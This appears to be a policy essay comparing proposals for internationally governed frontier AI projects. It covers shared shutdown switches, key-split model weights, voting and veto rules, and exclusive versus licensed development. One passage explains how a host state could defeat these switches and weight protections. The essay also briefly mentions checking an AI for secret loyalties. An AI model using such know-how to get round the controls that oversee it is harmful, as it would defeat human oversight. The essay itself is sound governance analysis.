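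| | Founders | Other member states | Non-members in good standing | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | In proportion to investment | In proportion to investment | Part of a reserved 10 percent | None |
| Use of released models | Yes | Yes | Yes, at low prices | No |
| Right to buy frontier chips | Yes | Yes | Not included | No |
| Shutdown switches | Yes | No | No | No |
| A part of the encrypted weights | Yes | No | No | No |

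Non-members in good standing would also receive a fair share of resources that AI makes newly valuable and a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade with the consortium.

Half of the project's datacenters would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all founding members would have access to switches that shut the datacenters down, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. Forethought wants these two safeguards mainly in case the United States creates AGI and then takes over the project.

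Forethought supports the plan for two reasons. It wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI for at least a short time, so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without losing a race, and it wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. It favors democracies as partners because each would insist on checks against the others. It would give the United States the largest share, 52 percent of the equity and the attached votes, because it believes the country would not join on weaker terms.

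The plan also depends on pressure from allies. A group of other democracies would first agree among themselves and then bargain with Washington. They could offer money, engineers and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. Forethought also mentions that some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on datacenters or war if the United States pursued AGI alone. Deterrent threats might therefore help to create the consortium.

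Forethought presents the plan as unfinished work that it does not intend to continue, and expects many of the details to be wrong. It worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power, and concedes that a well-regulated private industry might be better at avoiding concentrated power. It considers China's likely absence a drawback compared with a UN-led project, because that absence could lead to racing or conflict. It has also become less confident in the plan since the first draft, because it now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up only modestly and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems safe.

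The safeguards would seem weaker to China than to Germany. Eight American allies would be able to stop an American takeover, but China would have to trust them to do so on its behalf. The promise to respect China's sovereignty also faces the commitment problem that Fearon describes.

Timing makes this worse. Intelsat began with interim agreements that favored the United States, and the Europeans accepted them because everyone expected the American lead to shrink before the permanent ones were negotiated. Forethought would likewise postpone permanent terms until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. But Hadshar notes that the United States may be less willing to accept such an arrangement if its dominance is growing. A latecomer such as China would then negotiate from its weakest position.

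### How shared switches and divided weights would work

If any holder of a shutdown switch can use it alone, one nervous or bribed official can stop the project, but if many must agree, they may be too slow in an emergency. Suppose each of nine founders has a 5 percent chance in any year of mistakenly wanting a shutdown, and a 50 percent chance of acting in time when the danger is real. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

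| Founders needed | Mistaken shutdown within a year | Shutdown in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 percent | 99.8 percent |
| 3 | 0.8 percent | 91 percent |
| 6 | About 0.0001 percent | 25 percent |

Three looks like a sensible number, but allies share intelligence and loyalties, so they would tend to make the same mistakes or hesitate at the same time. A rival with one of the nine seats would also care who held the other eight. A rival that saw a danger and needed two more founders to agree would get them 96 percent of the time if each of the eight had an even chance of agreeing. It would get them only 19 percent of the time if the eight were the owner's close allies and each had a 10 percent chance of agreeing.

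Forethought suspects that the United States would not tolerate such switches. It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the other eight founders together owned half of the chips, they could halve the project's computing power but could not stop an American takeover.

Forethought suggests protecting the model weights with Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method. The project would encrypt the weights and split the key into nine shares, one for each founder. If two-thirds of the founders must agree, any six could combine their shares to recover the key, but five could learn nothing about it from theirs. The five English-speaking founders therefore could not unlock the model by themselves, and any four founders could keep it locked.

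This protects a model in storage better than one in use. Chips need the weights in a usable form to run a model, and training continually rewrites the weights, so in both cases a working copy sits on machines in some host country. Special hardware can make that copy difficult to extract, but a government that controls the building and has months to try would be hard to stop. A switch has a similar weakness, since the host can look for ways to disconnect it. Both protections probably work best against a sudden seizure, which would alert the other founders while they could still respond.

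### Building the threat into the agreement

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would give every member some means of stopping the project. It builds on MAIM and on earlier plans for a single international developer, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier computing power in a few secure sites, starting with existing large datacenters. Only its supervised sites could carry out AI research above a set computing threshold. The organization's executive would start with strong powers, as did the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, which brought the heavy industries of recent enemies under common rules in the 1950s. Once conditions were stable, states would gradually regain computing power for approved uses, under quotas reflecting population and need.

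The organization could punish a violator by restricting its access to models and, in serious cases, to computing power. Members could also act without the organization. A minority of them, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off computing sites remotely, and a large enough minority could impose a pause on AI development. As a last resort, a state with the necessary forces could bomb a site. The plan places the sites far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

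Here, authorization therefore does not exempt the project from deterrent threats. Members accept the common project because they can still destroy it, and the agreement governs when they should. This responds directly to the commitment problem, because a rival has less need to trust the organization's future leaders if it can still stop them without a majority on any board.

However, deliberate vulnerability would require members to trust the project more, because a mistaken attack would be so easy. In the model's starting case, where an attack costs 10 and works half the time, the rival holds back if it puts the chance of hostile use below about 3.9 percent. If remote siting makes an attack certain to work and cuts its cost to 5, that threshold falls to about 2.5 percent.

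The proposal also does not resolve a conflict between building defenses and preserving members' check on the organization. The organization may use its own AI to speed up defenses, including cyber defenses and military technology that favors the defender. If this succeeded, members might no longer be able to switch off or bomb its sites. A member that relied on being able to do so would have to oppose some of the most useful defensive work or accept that this check would not last.

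The last resort, a strike on a remote datacenter, may not be believable anyway. The proposal argues that a strike need not provoke a nuclear response, since Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without provoking one. But Russia was fighting a neighbor that has no nuclear weapons, and an American president might respond differently to missiles on American soil. Remote switches would matter more, since states could use them without starting a war.

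The plan also relies on threats to bring about this arrangement. France and Britain would warn allies and adversaries in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development they would act against. The author hopes that this would shock the public in other countries into supporting cooperation, but it could equally convince Americans that they were being blackmailed. If the plan fails, the author's second choice is an American-led project of democracies that pauses when AI begins to automate AI research. The author fears, however, that an alliance with a large lead might stop seeking wider cooperation and push China to escalate.

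### What access would give a rival

Both plans promise access. For a rival admitted to a frontier project, that could mean posts for its engineers, use of the models, a copy of the weights, research results, money or a veto. Some of these would mostly reassure the rival, while others would mostly make it stronger.

**Staff** from the rival country could notice a forbidden training run or a neglected safety test long before an inspector did. They would also learn the project's training methods, which are easier to remember than a centrifuge design. The project could limit what they learn by assigning them to testing, security and the control room, and keeping them off the teams that develop new training methods. They may also become less able to detect violations as AI takes over the research. The Multi-Sovereign proposal relies on French engineers inside the leading laboratories to warn the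 French government of a breakthrough, but only until AI does all of the research.

**Use of the models** helps the rival's economy and scientists, and narrows the gap between it and the owner. It is one of the safer things to share because the owner can log what users ask, refuse dangerous requests and cut off the service. But that control also makes it weak protection for the rival, since the owner would probably cut off an enemy first. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* criticizes Washington for refusing to provide the most advanced American models to foreign nationals after the release of Mythos and Fable. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, was generally available, but a foreign government would remember how quickly access had disappeared. A rival can also train its own model on the answers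 it receives, so even restricted use improves its AI capabilities a little.

**A full copy of the weights** would protect a rival from domination more than any other benefit, but it would also arm the rival the most, since the rival could retrain the model as it liked. Even with the copy, a rival with fewer chips might feel safer and still fall behind. If the owner could run the equivalent of a million researchers, a rival with a tenth as many chips could run only 100,000. Giving the rival part of an encryption key would suit the owner better, because the rival could block the model's release from storage but would have nothing to run. Under Forethought's plan, however, only founders receive part of the key.

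Members would need to sort **research results** before sharing them. Almost any country would welcome medical discoveries. A method for detecting deception by AI would make accidents less likely in every country that used it. Training techniques would mostly help the rival build its own system. Many findings fall in between. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a more dependable weapon. Intelsat's rule of free access to all technical information would be reckless for a frontier project, and Hadshar suggests giving full technical access only to a few founders.

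**Revenue** strengthens a rival slowly, through what the money can buy. Forethought reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries in good standing, half split equally among them and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, China would receive roughly 1 percent of the profits. On profits of $10 trillion a year, that would be about $100 billion, compared with $5.2 trillion for the United States. The payment is large enough to be welcome, but a government worried about relative power would notice that the American share was about fifty times its own.

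**A veto over uses** addresses the fear of domination most directly, because it lets a rival prevent an act without gaining the ability to perform it. The veto might cover only military operations, changes to the model's basic instructions, and the start of an intelligence recursion. Forethought's draft treaty has a related rule that the AI should not be loyal to any one country or person. In either case, the rival needs a way to check that the system obeys the rule and has no secret loyalty, and a physical means of stopping a forbidden use. The owner would worry that the rival might block a defensive use in a crisis, or demand trade concessions before agreeing to a harmless one.

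The most promising terms for a rival are therefore a narrow veto, part of the key, and posts in the control room, with medical results and limited use of the model as an early reward. These terms would let the rival monitor and stop the project but give it relatively little help in building a copy. The owner would also have to let an adversary interrupt its most valuable system, which may be harder to justify at home than sharing the profits.

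### Chinese and American positions

China has founded an international AI organization, but it would not build or approve frontier systems. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said it would start with technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

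President Xi Jinping told the accompanying summit that AI development should be a "symphony of international cooperation", not a solo performance by one country. By mid-August the organization had 38 signatories, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). In November, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reported that China's legislature had since ratified the agreement.

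SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a WAICO council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. WAICO's priorities are to train people and promote joint research, match AI suppliers with countries that need AI, and support the UN's work. China has also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). These benefits are for countries with little AI of their own, and none of the three priorities involves authorizing a frontier project.

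WAICO's membership would also limit what its authorization could achieve. Russia, Pakistan and Iran are members. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, lists the United States, every EU member state, Japan, South Korea and India among the non-members. The organization is formally open to all states, but Hárs notes that Xi presented it as a project for the Global South, which may have discouraged others. The United States would probably learn as little from WAICO's approval of a Chinese frontier project as China would from a vote by the Five Eyes.

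The United States prefers partnerships that it leads. US official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the country rejected centralized international control of AI, and at India's AI summit in February 2026 he offered to help partner countries achieve strategic autonomy. The main US grouping is Pax Silica, a non-binding framework launched in 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models. Germany and the EU signed on in June 2026, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). The consortia in the American AI Exports Program sell American AI abroad with government help, but do not give foreign governments a share in developing it.

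In the same month, 35 countries signed an American "Declaration on AI Opportunity", as Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported. By August the State Department had drafted a letter telling them they could not belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival framework. According to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, the draft reads, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Washington had not sent the letter when news of it appeared, and Al Manassa noted that it was not a binding decision.

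Kazakhstan, which The Jerusalem Post describes as a potential source of critical minerals, has joined both groups. The letter would press it to choose between them. Neither government has proposed a joint institution that would give both power over a frontier project. Their bilateral dialogue, which began two months after WAICO's founding, covers risks and incidents.

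## Voting rules and the power to block

A seat in a joint institution protects a rival only if its vote can prevent something it fears. The members of a body that oversees a frontier project would face four kinds of decision, and each could have its own voting rule:

- whether the project may start
- whether it may enter each new stage, such as a larger training run or an intelligence recursion
- how anyone may use the finished system
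- whether the work must halt

### Starting, using and stopping

Governments would vote on whether to start the project when they knew least about it. Nobody could yet show what the system would be able to do, whether its engineers could control it, or who would govern the host country by the time it was ready. A rival that could veto only the start would have to judge all of this in advance, and once it agreed, it could not block any later step. The harm it fears would come later, if the owner used the finished system against it or the engineers lost control.

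In the starting case of the model of the rival's choice, the rival attacks because it sees a 10 percent chance of hostile use, which puts the left side at 41 against a cost of 10. Suppose the rival also has the right to halt the project and would foresee hostile use in four cases out of five. The left side then falls to 1, and the rival does not attack. If it would foresee hostile use only half of the time, the left side is 16 and it attacks. The break-even point is about 62 percent, so the right to halt the project is worth little to a rival without inspectors or staff who can warn it in time.

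A rival with a dependable right to stop a project would hardly need a vote on whether it starts, since the rival could halt the work on the first day. A right to approve each new stage is nearly as strong, but it gives the rival no say during a stage. If AI systems were doing the research, a project might become dangerous within a single approved stage. A veto over uses is still worth having after training ends, because the rival may want to block any military use while letting the system continue to find medicines.

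### What happens when the members disagree

In *Veto Players*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2002) defines a veto player as anyone who must agree before the status quo can change. A veto therefore protects whatever happens without an agreement. Before a project starts, it doesn't go ahead without an agreement, so a veto helps the rival. Once the project is running, if halting it takes a joint decision, it continues without one, so a veto helps the owner. Bernard Baruch had a similar worry in 1946 when he refused to let a permanent member of the UN Security Council veto its own punishment.

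In a simple example, the pace of work ranges from 0 (a full stop) to 10 (full speed). The owner wants 9, the rival wants 3, and each prefers a pace closer to its own ideal. If the project is running at 7 and any change needs both to agree, the pace stays at 7, because the owner rejects any slower pace and the rival rejects any faster one. But if the work stops unless both agree to continue, the rival accepts any pace between 0 and 6, and so does the owner, who prefers a slow project to none. Tsebelis calls such a range of acceptable changes the winset of the status quo.

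Where they end up within that range depends on who makes the proposal, whom Tsebelis calls the agenda setter. If the owner can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose a pace just under 6, while the rival in the same position would propose 3. In a real project the host country and its engineers would probably write most of the proposals, so a rival that could only vote yes or no would get less than it might expect from having a veto.

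A rival should ask for a rule under which the work stops unless the members renew their consent. The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal worked this way for sanctions relief, which would end after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to continue it. The owner would risk losing the project to a single refusal, just as one veto can block the renewal of an expiring Security Council mandate.

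### Four voting rules

Under unanimity, every member can veto a decision. In the UN Security Council, only the five permanent members have a veto. A weighted majority gives some members more votes than others, usually because of their size or investment. A double majority requires a proposal to win two separate counts, such as one by country and one by population, so that neither a few large members nor many small ones can decide alone.

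One way to compare these rules is to count the combinations of votes that would pass a proposal. Fifteen members who each vote yes or no can produce 32,768 combinations. *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS* (Tsebelis, 2005) makes this count for the European Union's Council of Ministers, which had fifteen members and weighted votes at the time of the 2001 Treaty of Nice. The other rows are calculated the same way and leave out abstentions.

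| Rule for fifteen members | Needed to pass | Smallest group that can block | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 members | 8 members | 50 percent |
| Two-thirds majority | 10 members | 6 members | 15 percent |
| Weighted majority (EU before Nice) | 62 of 87 votes | 3 large members | 7.8 percent |
| Security Council | 9 members, including all 5 permanent ones | 1 permanent member | 2.6 percent |
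| Unanimity | 15 members | 1 member | 0.003 percent |

A blocking minority is a group just large enough to stop a decision. Governments value the chance to be in one so highly that they will hold up a whole treaty to keep it. In the negotiations over the EU's Treaty of Nice, each country insisted on the measure of a majority that suited it, and the negotiators ended up requiring all three: weighted votes, a majority of countries, and 62 percent of the population. Tsebelis calculated that once the EU had 25 members, only 3.6 percent of the possible combinations of countries could pass a decision under these rules.

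A convention then proposed a double majority of half the countries and 60 percent of the population, which would have raised the share of combinations that could pass a proposal to 22.5 percent. Spain and Poland vetoed it. The Nice rules had given each of them 27 votes to Germany's 29, although they had about half its population, and no formula based on population could offer them as much. The 2004 compromise raised both thresholds, which lowered the share to 10.1 percent. It also required at least four countries to form a blocking minority, so that three large ones could not block a proposal by themselves.

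Negotiators over an AI project might well want a clause that keeps one difficult member from halting the work. But that clause would remove a rival's reason for joining if it had joined to be able to stop the project alone.

### The arithmetic of "Intelsat for AGI"

In Forethought's plan for an allied consortium, votes are proportional to equity. The United States has 52 percent, the other eight founders have 15 percent between them, countries in good standing share a reserved 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent is for sale to new members. Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need a double majority, meaning two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six out of nine.

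If all the equity were voted, the United States could block any major decision, because everyone else would have only 48 percent of the votes. Any four founders could also block one, however little equity they held. The rest of the world would find it harder. Even a rival that held the whole reserved 10 percent and all 23 percent for sale would have 33 percent of the votes, just short of the third it would need to block. The nine founders could outvote it with 67 percent, but only if they all agreed. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares and one of them sided with the rival, the yes votes would drop to about 65 percent and the proposal would fail.

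No real rival would hold that much, because the reserved equity is for many countries. It is also unclear whether this equity would carry votes, since Forethought's draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. Companies may buy equity but get no votes with it, which changes the result considerably.

| Equity that votes | United States | Other eight founders | Everyone else |
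|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52 percent | 15 percent | 33 percent |
| All except the 23 percent, which companies have bought | 67.5 percent | 19.5 percent | 13 percent |
| All except the reserved 10 percent | 57.8 percent | 16.7 percent | 25.6 percent |
| Neither the 23 percent nor the reserved 10 percent | 77.6 percent | 22.4 percent | None |

In the second case the United States holds 52 of the 77 votes, slightly more than two thirds, so it could pass major decisions without anyone else's vote. The only remaining restraint would be the requirement for six founders, which is in Forethought's outline of the plan but not in the draft treaty. The treaty requires only two thirds of the votes, so under it the United States could decide alone when to deploy a model, and could even amend the treaty.

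The project might begin in this position. Forethought wants the 23 percent sold in stages. If unsold equity doesn't vote, the United States would hold two thirds of the vote until other governments had bought more than one percentage point. During this period, the consortium would presumably choose the company that builds the AI, and perhaps settle the AI's basic instructions.

The list of major decisions includes the choice of company, limits on the AI's basic instructions, deployment, the release of weights, and enforcement of the consortium's agreements. The United States could therefore veto enforcement against itself. An order to halt a training run is not on the list, so it would seem to need only a simple majority, which the United States could grant or refuse alone. Members holding two thirds of the votes must first approve a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety measures for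 each level of capability, and that policy could specify when work has to stop. If it did not, the other founders would have to rely on their shutdown switches, which China, as a later member, would not have.

The original Intelsat gave the United States an even larger share at first, 60.1 percent, but required it to get other members' support more often. According to Hadshar, fourteen important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so some Europeans had to agree. For decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the additional share required fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not prevent them. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreement later capped the American share at 40 percent.

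### What a voting-power index misses

A member's share of the vote can be a poor guide to its influence. A voting-power index measures influence by counting the winning combinations of votes that would fail if that member changed sides. On the UN Security Council, a permanent member could reverse the result in all 848 winning combinations, but an elected member could do so in only 84.

If the rival again has 33 percent and the other eight founders have equal shares, 94 combinations of founders could pass a major decision. The United States could defeat the decision in all 94 cases by changing its vote, and the rival could do so in 92. By this measure, they are almost equally powerful.

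Tsebelis objects to such indices because they ignore what the members want, and this case supports his objection. In one of the two combinations where the rival cannot reverse the result, all nine founders vote yes and the rival votes no. The index counts this as one combination among many, but it is the one the rival has most reason to fear, and it may be the usual one if the founders are close allies. A guaranteed veto would protect the rival however the others voted.

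### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give that guarantee to both the United States and China. Their draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban frontier projects until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely. Its Executive Council starts with only the two countries as members, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that it may never have others. The Council can act only by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the agreement's technical body.

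The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, a thousandth of Forethought's threshold, though the technical body may make exceptions for safe purposes such as medical technology. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side may refuse. An authorized frontier project would probably require an amendment, which both countries would have to accept. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution among the possible conditions for eventually lifting the ban.

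Both countries thus have a strong veto over starting a training run, but their power to stop one is less certain. The technical body may order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behavior. But if the general veto over its decisions is read literally, the country doing the training could cancel the pause. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites also need consensus, so a suspected country could block an inspection of itself.

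An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, had the opposite weakness. Its council had fifteen seats, five of them for the Security Council's permanent members, but no vetoes. A majority could order an inspection even if the United States and China both objected. That would help stop violations, but it is hard to imagine either government signing such a treaty. If the agency did not respond within 30 days to a report of a planned training run, the run could go ahead, whereas the later version treats a lack of response as a refusal. The agency could, however, extend the 30-day deadline as often as it liked.

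Scher and colleagues address blocked inspections by letting each of the two countries act without the Council's prior approval. Each would keep watching the other with its own intelligence services. If one found credible evidence of forbidden work, it could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage or military strikes as a last resort, and the Council would review them afterwards. The attacker would sit on that Council and could presumably block a finding against itself. The agreement would therefore rely on the deterrent threat when the Council can't vote to stop the work.

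They also mention some stronger devices left out of the draft. Each country could install switches in the other's datacenters that permanently shut down the chips, or manufacturers could build chips that need continuing approval from several governments to work. If those governments disagreed, the chips would stop working, so a rival could halt a project without winning a vote or launching a missile.

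### Reassurance and paralysis

The more members can each block a project, the less likely it is to be approved. Suppose a project must pass six stages, and each member independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing at each stage. If approval must be unanimous, a body of two would approve all six stages 54 percent of the time, a body of five 21 percent, and a body of nine only 6 percent. If six votes out of nine were enough, the project would pass more than 99 percent of the time, but a rival on that body could not block any stage alone.

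Tsebelis expects change to become harder as veto players grow further apart in what they want, not only as their number grows. A council of two can therefore be as immobile as a larger one if the two are the United States and China. He does not regard this as good or bad in itself, because people who like the status quo have reason to want a system that rarely changes. For an AI project, it therefore matters whether a deadlocked council would leave the machines on or off.

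Deadlock can also destroy an institution. Tsebelis argues that a presidential system unable to solve its problems may give way to military rule. The host of a frontier project might similarly lose patience with its partners and take over the datacenters. A milder danger is that the institution's staff become independent. In his work on the EU, Tsebelis finds that officials and judges gain power when legislators cannot agree to overrule them. If a consortium's board could not agree on instructions, the company building the AI might make the choices itself. Scher and colleagues avoid this by letting either country alone overrule the technical body, but the body can then do little against either country.

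They see an advantage in consensus, because neither country could weaken the limits on its own under short-term pressure. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. A country that wanted to train a larger model might therefore only have to wait a month. To limit delay, Forethought keeps the two-thirds rule for major decisions and leaves the rest to the American majority. This would be quick, but it offers little to anyone who fears the United States.

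How much a delay hurts the owner depends on who else is building. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause on others, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. An owner could therefore tolerate a slow council more easily if its main competitor had to wait for it too.

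Governments would also have a reason not to veto carelessly if their own projects could be delayed too. In the Scher draft, American and Chinese inspectors can each refuse the other country's training runs, so a government that refused everything could expect the same treatment. If there were only one project, in the owner's country, a rival with a veto could refuse stage after stage and lose only its share of the benefits.

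## One exclusive project or several licensed national projects

An exclusive mandate allows only one project to work above a set level of capability or computing power. Licensing allows several national projects to work above that level, as long as each keeps to the same terms. This choice is separate from membership, since an exclusive project could have many owners and a licensed one could belong to a single government. A rival in an exclusive project has to rely on its seat, its veto or its part of a key, whereas a license lets it build its own system.

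Proposals for either one exclusive project or several licensed national projects usually set the threshold for authorization in computing operations, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

### One project and a ban on the rest

The exclusive model goes back to *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world with the right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban every other training run above a threshold. The paper suggested 10^24 operations, at a time when GPT-4 was among the largest models. Cloud-computing companies already tracked the size of their customers' training runs, so governments could order them to refuse the largest. Later the members would also track advanced chips and deny them to states that stayed out.

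All the research would take place in one of the most secure facilities on Earth. Its sensitive computers would be disconnected from outside networks, and its scientists would do compartmentalized work, undergo background checks, and have their private lives monitored. Hausenloy and colleagues mentioned Singapore as a possible site because it is stable and has good relations with both the United States and China.

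The consortium would first try to build models that it could prove safe and that were as capable as existing ones. If it succeeded, it would slowly make the safe models more capable, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would share the benefits equitably, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on. Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that wide membership conflicts with tight security, and suggested that many states take part in the ban but few in the most advanced research. They explicitly set aside the question of whether governments would agree to such a plan.

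They preferred one facility to inspections of many because a system might improve rapidly during training, and a test of the finished model would then come too late. Somebody would have to watch the training constantly and be able to abort it.

Forethought gives further reasons for a single project in its 2026 plan, mainly that a project without competitors can slow down. Pauses of only a few months might be very valuable while AI is improving itself. The project could also develop abilities with less military use first, refuse certain dangerous uses, and protect its weights more easily.

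However, to get far enough ahead to pause safely, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would make AGI arrive sooner and thinks the extra control is worth it. A rival outside the project might well disagree, because it would see the acceleration first and have to trust that the slowdown would follow.

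Forethought's monopoly is also looser than MAGIC's. Members may train their own models above 10^27 operations if the consortium approves and can check that the members aren't making the model able to meaningfully automate AI research. The monopoly therefore covers development that could lead to an intelligence recursion, while members can train large models for other purposes under license.

### Several projects on common terms

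*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposed an international organization that would certify states instead of companies or projects. To earn a certificate, a state would need laws that met international standards and regulators able to enforce them. The state might then have to license frontier models (for example, those trained with more than 10^24 operations), the companies that train them, and datacenters with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed datacenter could not sell computing power to an unlicensed company.

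Certified states would enforce the scheme through trade. They would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips. If certification required these trade rules, violators would be excluded from the market automatically, and nobody would have to gather the political will to punish each one. Similarly, the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's aviation regulators fall short of international standards. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a very large market left the scheme, others might follow.

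They leave supervision of companies to the home government, partly to prevent leaks. Foreign inspectors would probably need to see a laboratory's training methods to judge whether its systems were safe, and could take that knowledge home.

The scheme covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues exclude systems that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services because they expect military arms control to be slower and harder. That exclusion made sense for a plan about public safety, but it leaves a large gap if the aim is to stop deterrent threats, because a state could keep its certificate while its defense ministry trained the system its rival feared.

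*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025), a blueprint written in September 2024, relies more heavily on controlling access to chips. National regulators might eventually have to approve each frontier training run in advance, as they do rocket launches. An International AI Agency would set standards and monitor the projects directly. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states that met those standards could import large numbers of the latest chips. A state could not get around this for long by stockpiling, because chips become outdated within a few years.

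Belfield's blueprint includes both licensing and a frontier project led by the United States with its allies and private companies. That project might later absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers might sell their best chips only to it for a time. Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. Licensing could therefore give way to a near-monopoly, at least among the allies.

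Scher and colleagues propose much lower limits, requiring approval above 10^22 operations and banning anything above 10^24. To get approval, a developer must first submit all its code and data, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that could go unmonitored, take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and would need about two years to reach 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken three times the upper limit, so the proposal would not license frontier projects, but it does show in detail how two rivals might license each other's work.

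| Plan | Threshold in operations | Who may train above it |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | 10^24 | The consortium only |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24, as an example | Licensed companies in certified states |
| Belfield | 10^26 | Projects that satisfy their national regulator |
| Forethought | 10^27 | The consortium, and others with its approval |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Projects with American and Chinese approval, up to 10^24 |

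These numbers would all soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations could produce what once took 10^24. Any licensing body would have to keep lowering its thresholds, and so regulate smaller and smaller computers.

### Why a rival might accept licenses

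Belfield argues that an adversary that cannot win the race has three options: accept American hegemony, reach an agreement with the United States, or threaten escalation. Licensing is an agreement that requires relatively little trust, because the rival keeps its own engineers, chips and models and could respond in kind if the other side used AI against it.

In the model of the rival's choice, this lowers both the chance of hostile use (q) and the loss the rival would suffer (V). If each falls by half, to 5 percent and 500, the left side drops from 41 to 3, well below the attack's cost of 10. A rival with its own system may expect no benefit from the other side's. The left side is then 12.5, and the rival would still attack at a cost of 10. But it could now lose its own project in a reprisal, which should raise the cost of attacking above 12.5.

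These improvements depend on the two projects staying roughly level, and common terms do not guarantee that they will.

### When the stronger licensee pulls ahead

Suppose powers A and B are both licensed to train models using up to the same number of operations. Fearon's model of preventive war gives an estimate of how big a lead B would tolerate. With the earlier values (even odds today, a war cost of 1 and a weight of 0.9 on the next period), B fights if it expects A's chance of winning a war to rise above 56.7 percent.

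We can turn this into a lead in AI by assuming that A's odds of winning (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) equal the ratio of the two powers' AI capabilities. B then fights if it expects A to become more than 1.31 times as capable as B. If capability means the computing power B would need to match A with B's own methods, and methods improve threefold each year, that lead equals about three months of research.

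Under that assumption, AI is far more decisive in war than it is today. The answer changes a great deal if a lead in AI has less effect on the outcome.

| A's odds of winning depend on | Lead at which B fights | Equivalent lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio of capabilities | 1.3 times | 3 months |
| Its square root | 1.7 times | 6 months |
| Its tenth root | 15 times | 29 months |

As long as nuclear retaliation works, the bottom row is probably closer to the truth, and B can tolerate a two-year lead. If AI began to reveal where B's submarines were, the situation would move toward the top row, and B might threaten A over a lead it had tolerated for years.

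B also acts on the lead it expects A to gain, so threats can return while the two are still equally capable. If A was already 1.5 times as capable as B when the licenses began, B would fight in the top-row case only if it expected the ratio to exceed about 2.1. An unequal arrangement can therefore last if the gap stops growing. A slowly growing gap is also easier to tolerate than this one-step example implies, because A and B can renegotiate as it grows.

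Sudden changes are more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. If A found a comparable improvement and kept it secret, A would pass the limits in the first two rows at once without breaking any rule about the size of training runs. Automated research could have a similar effect. If A's methods began to improve ten times as fast as B's, A would gain a 29-month lead in a little over three months.

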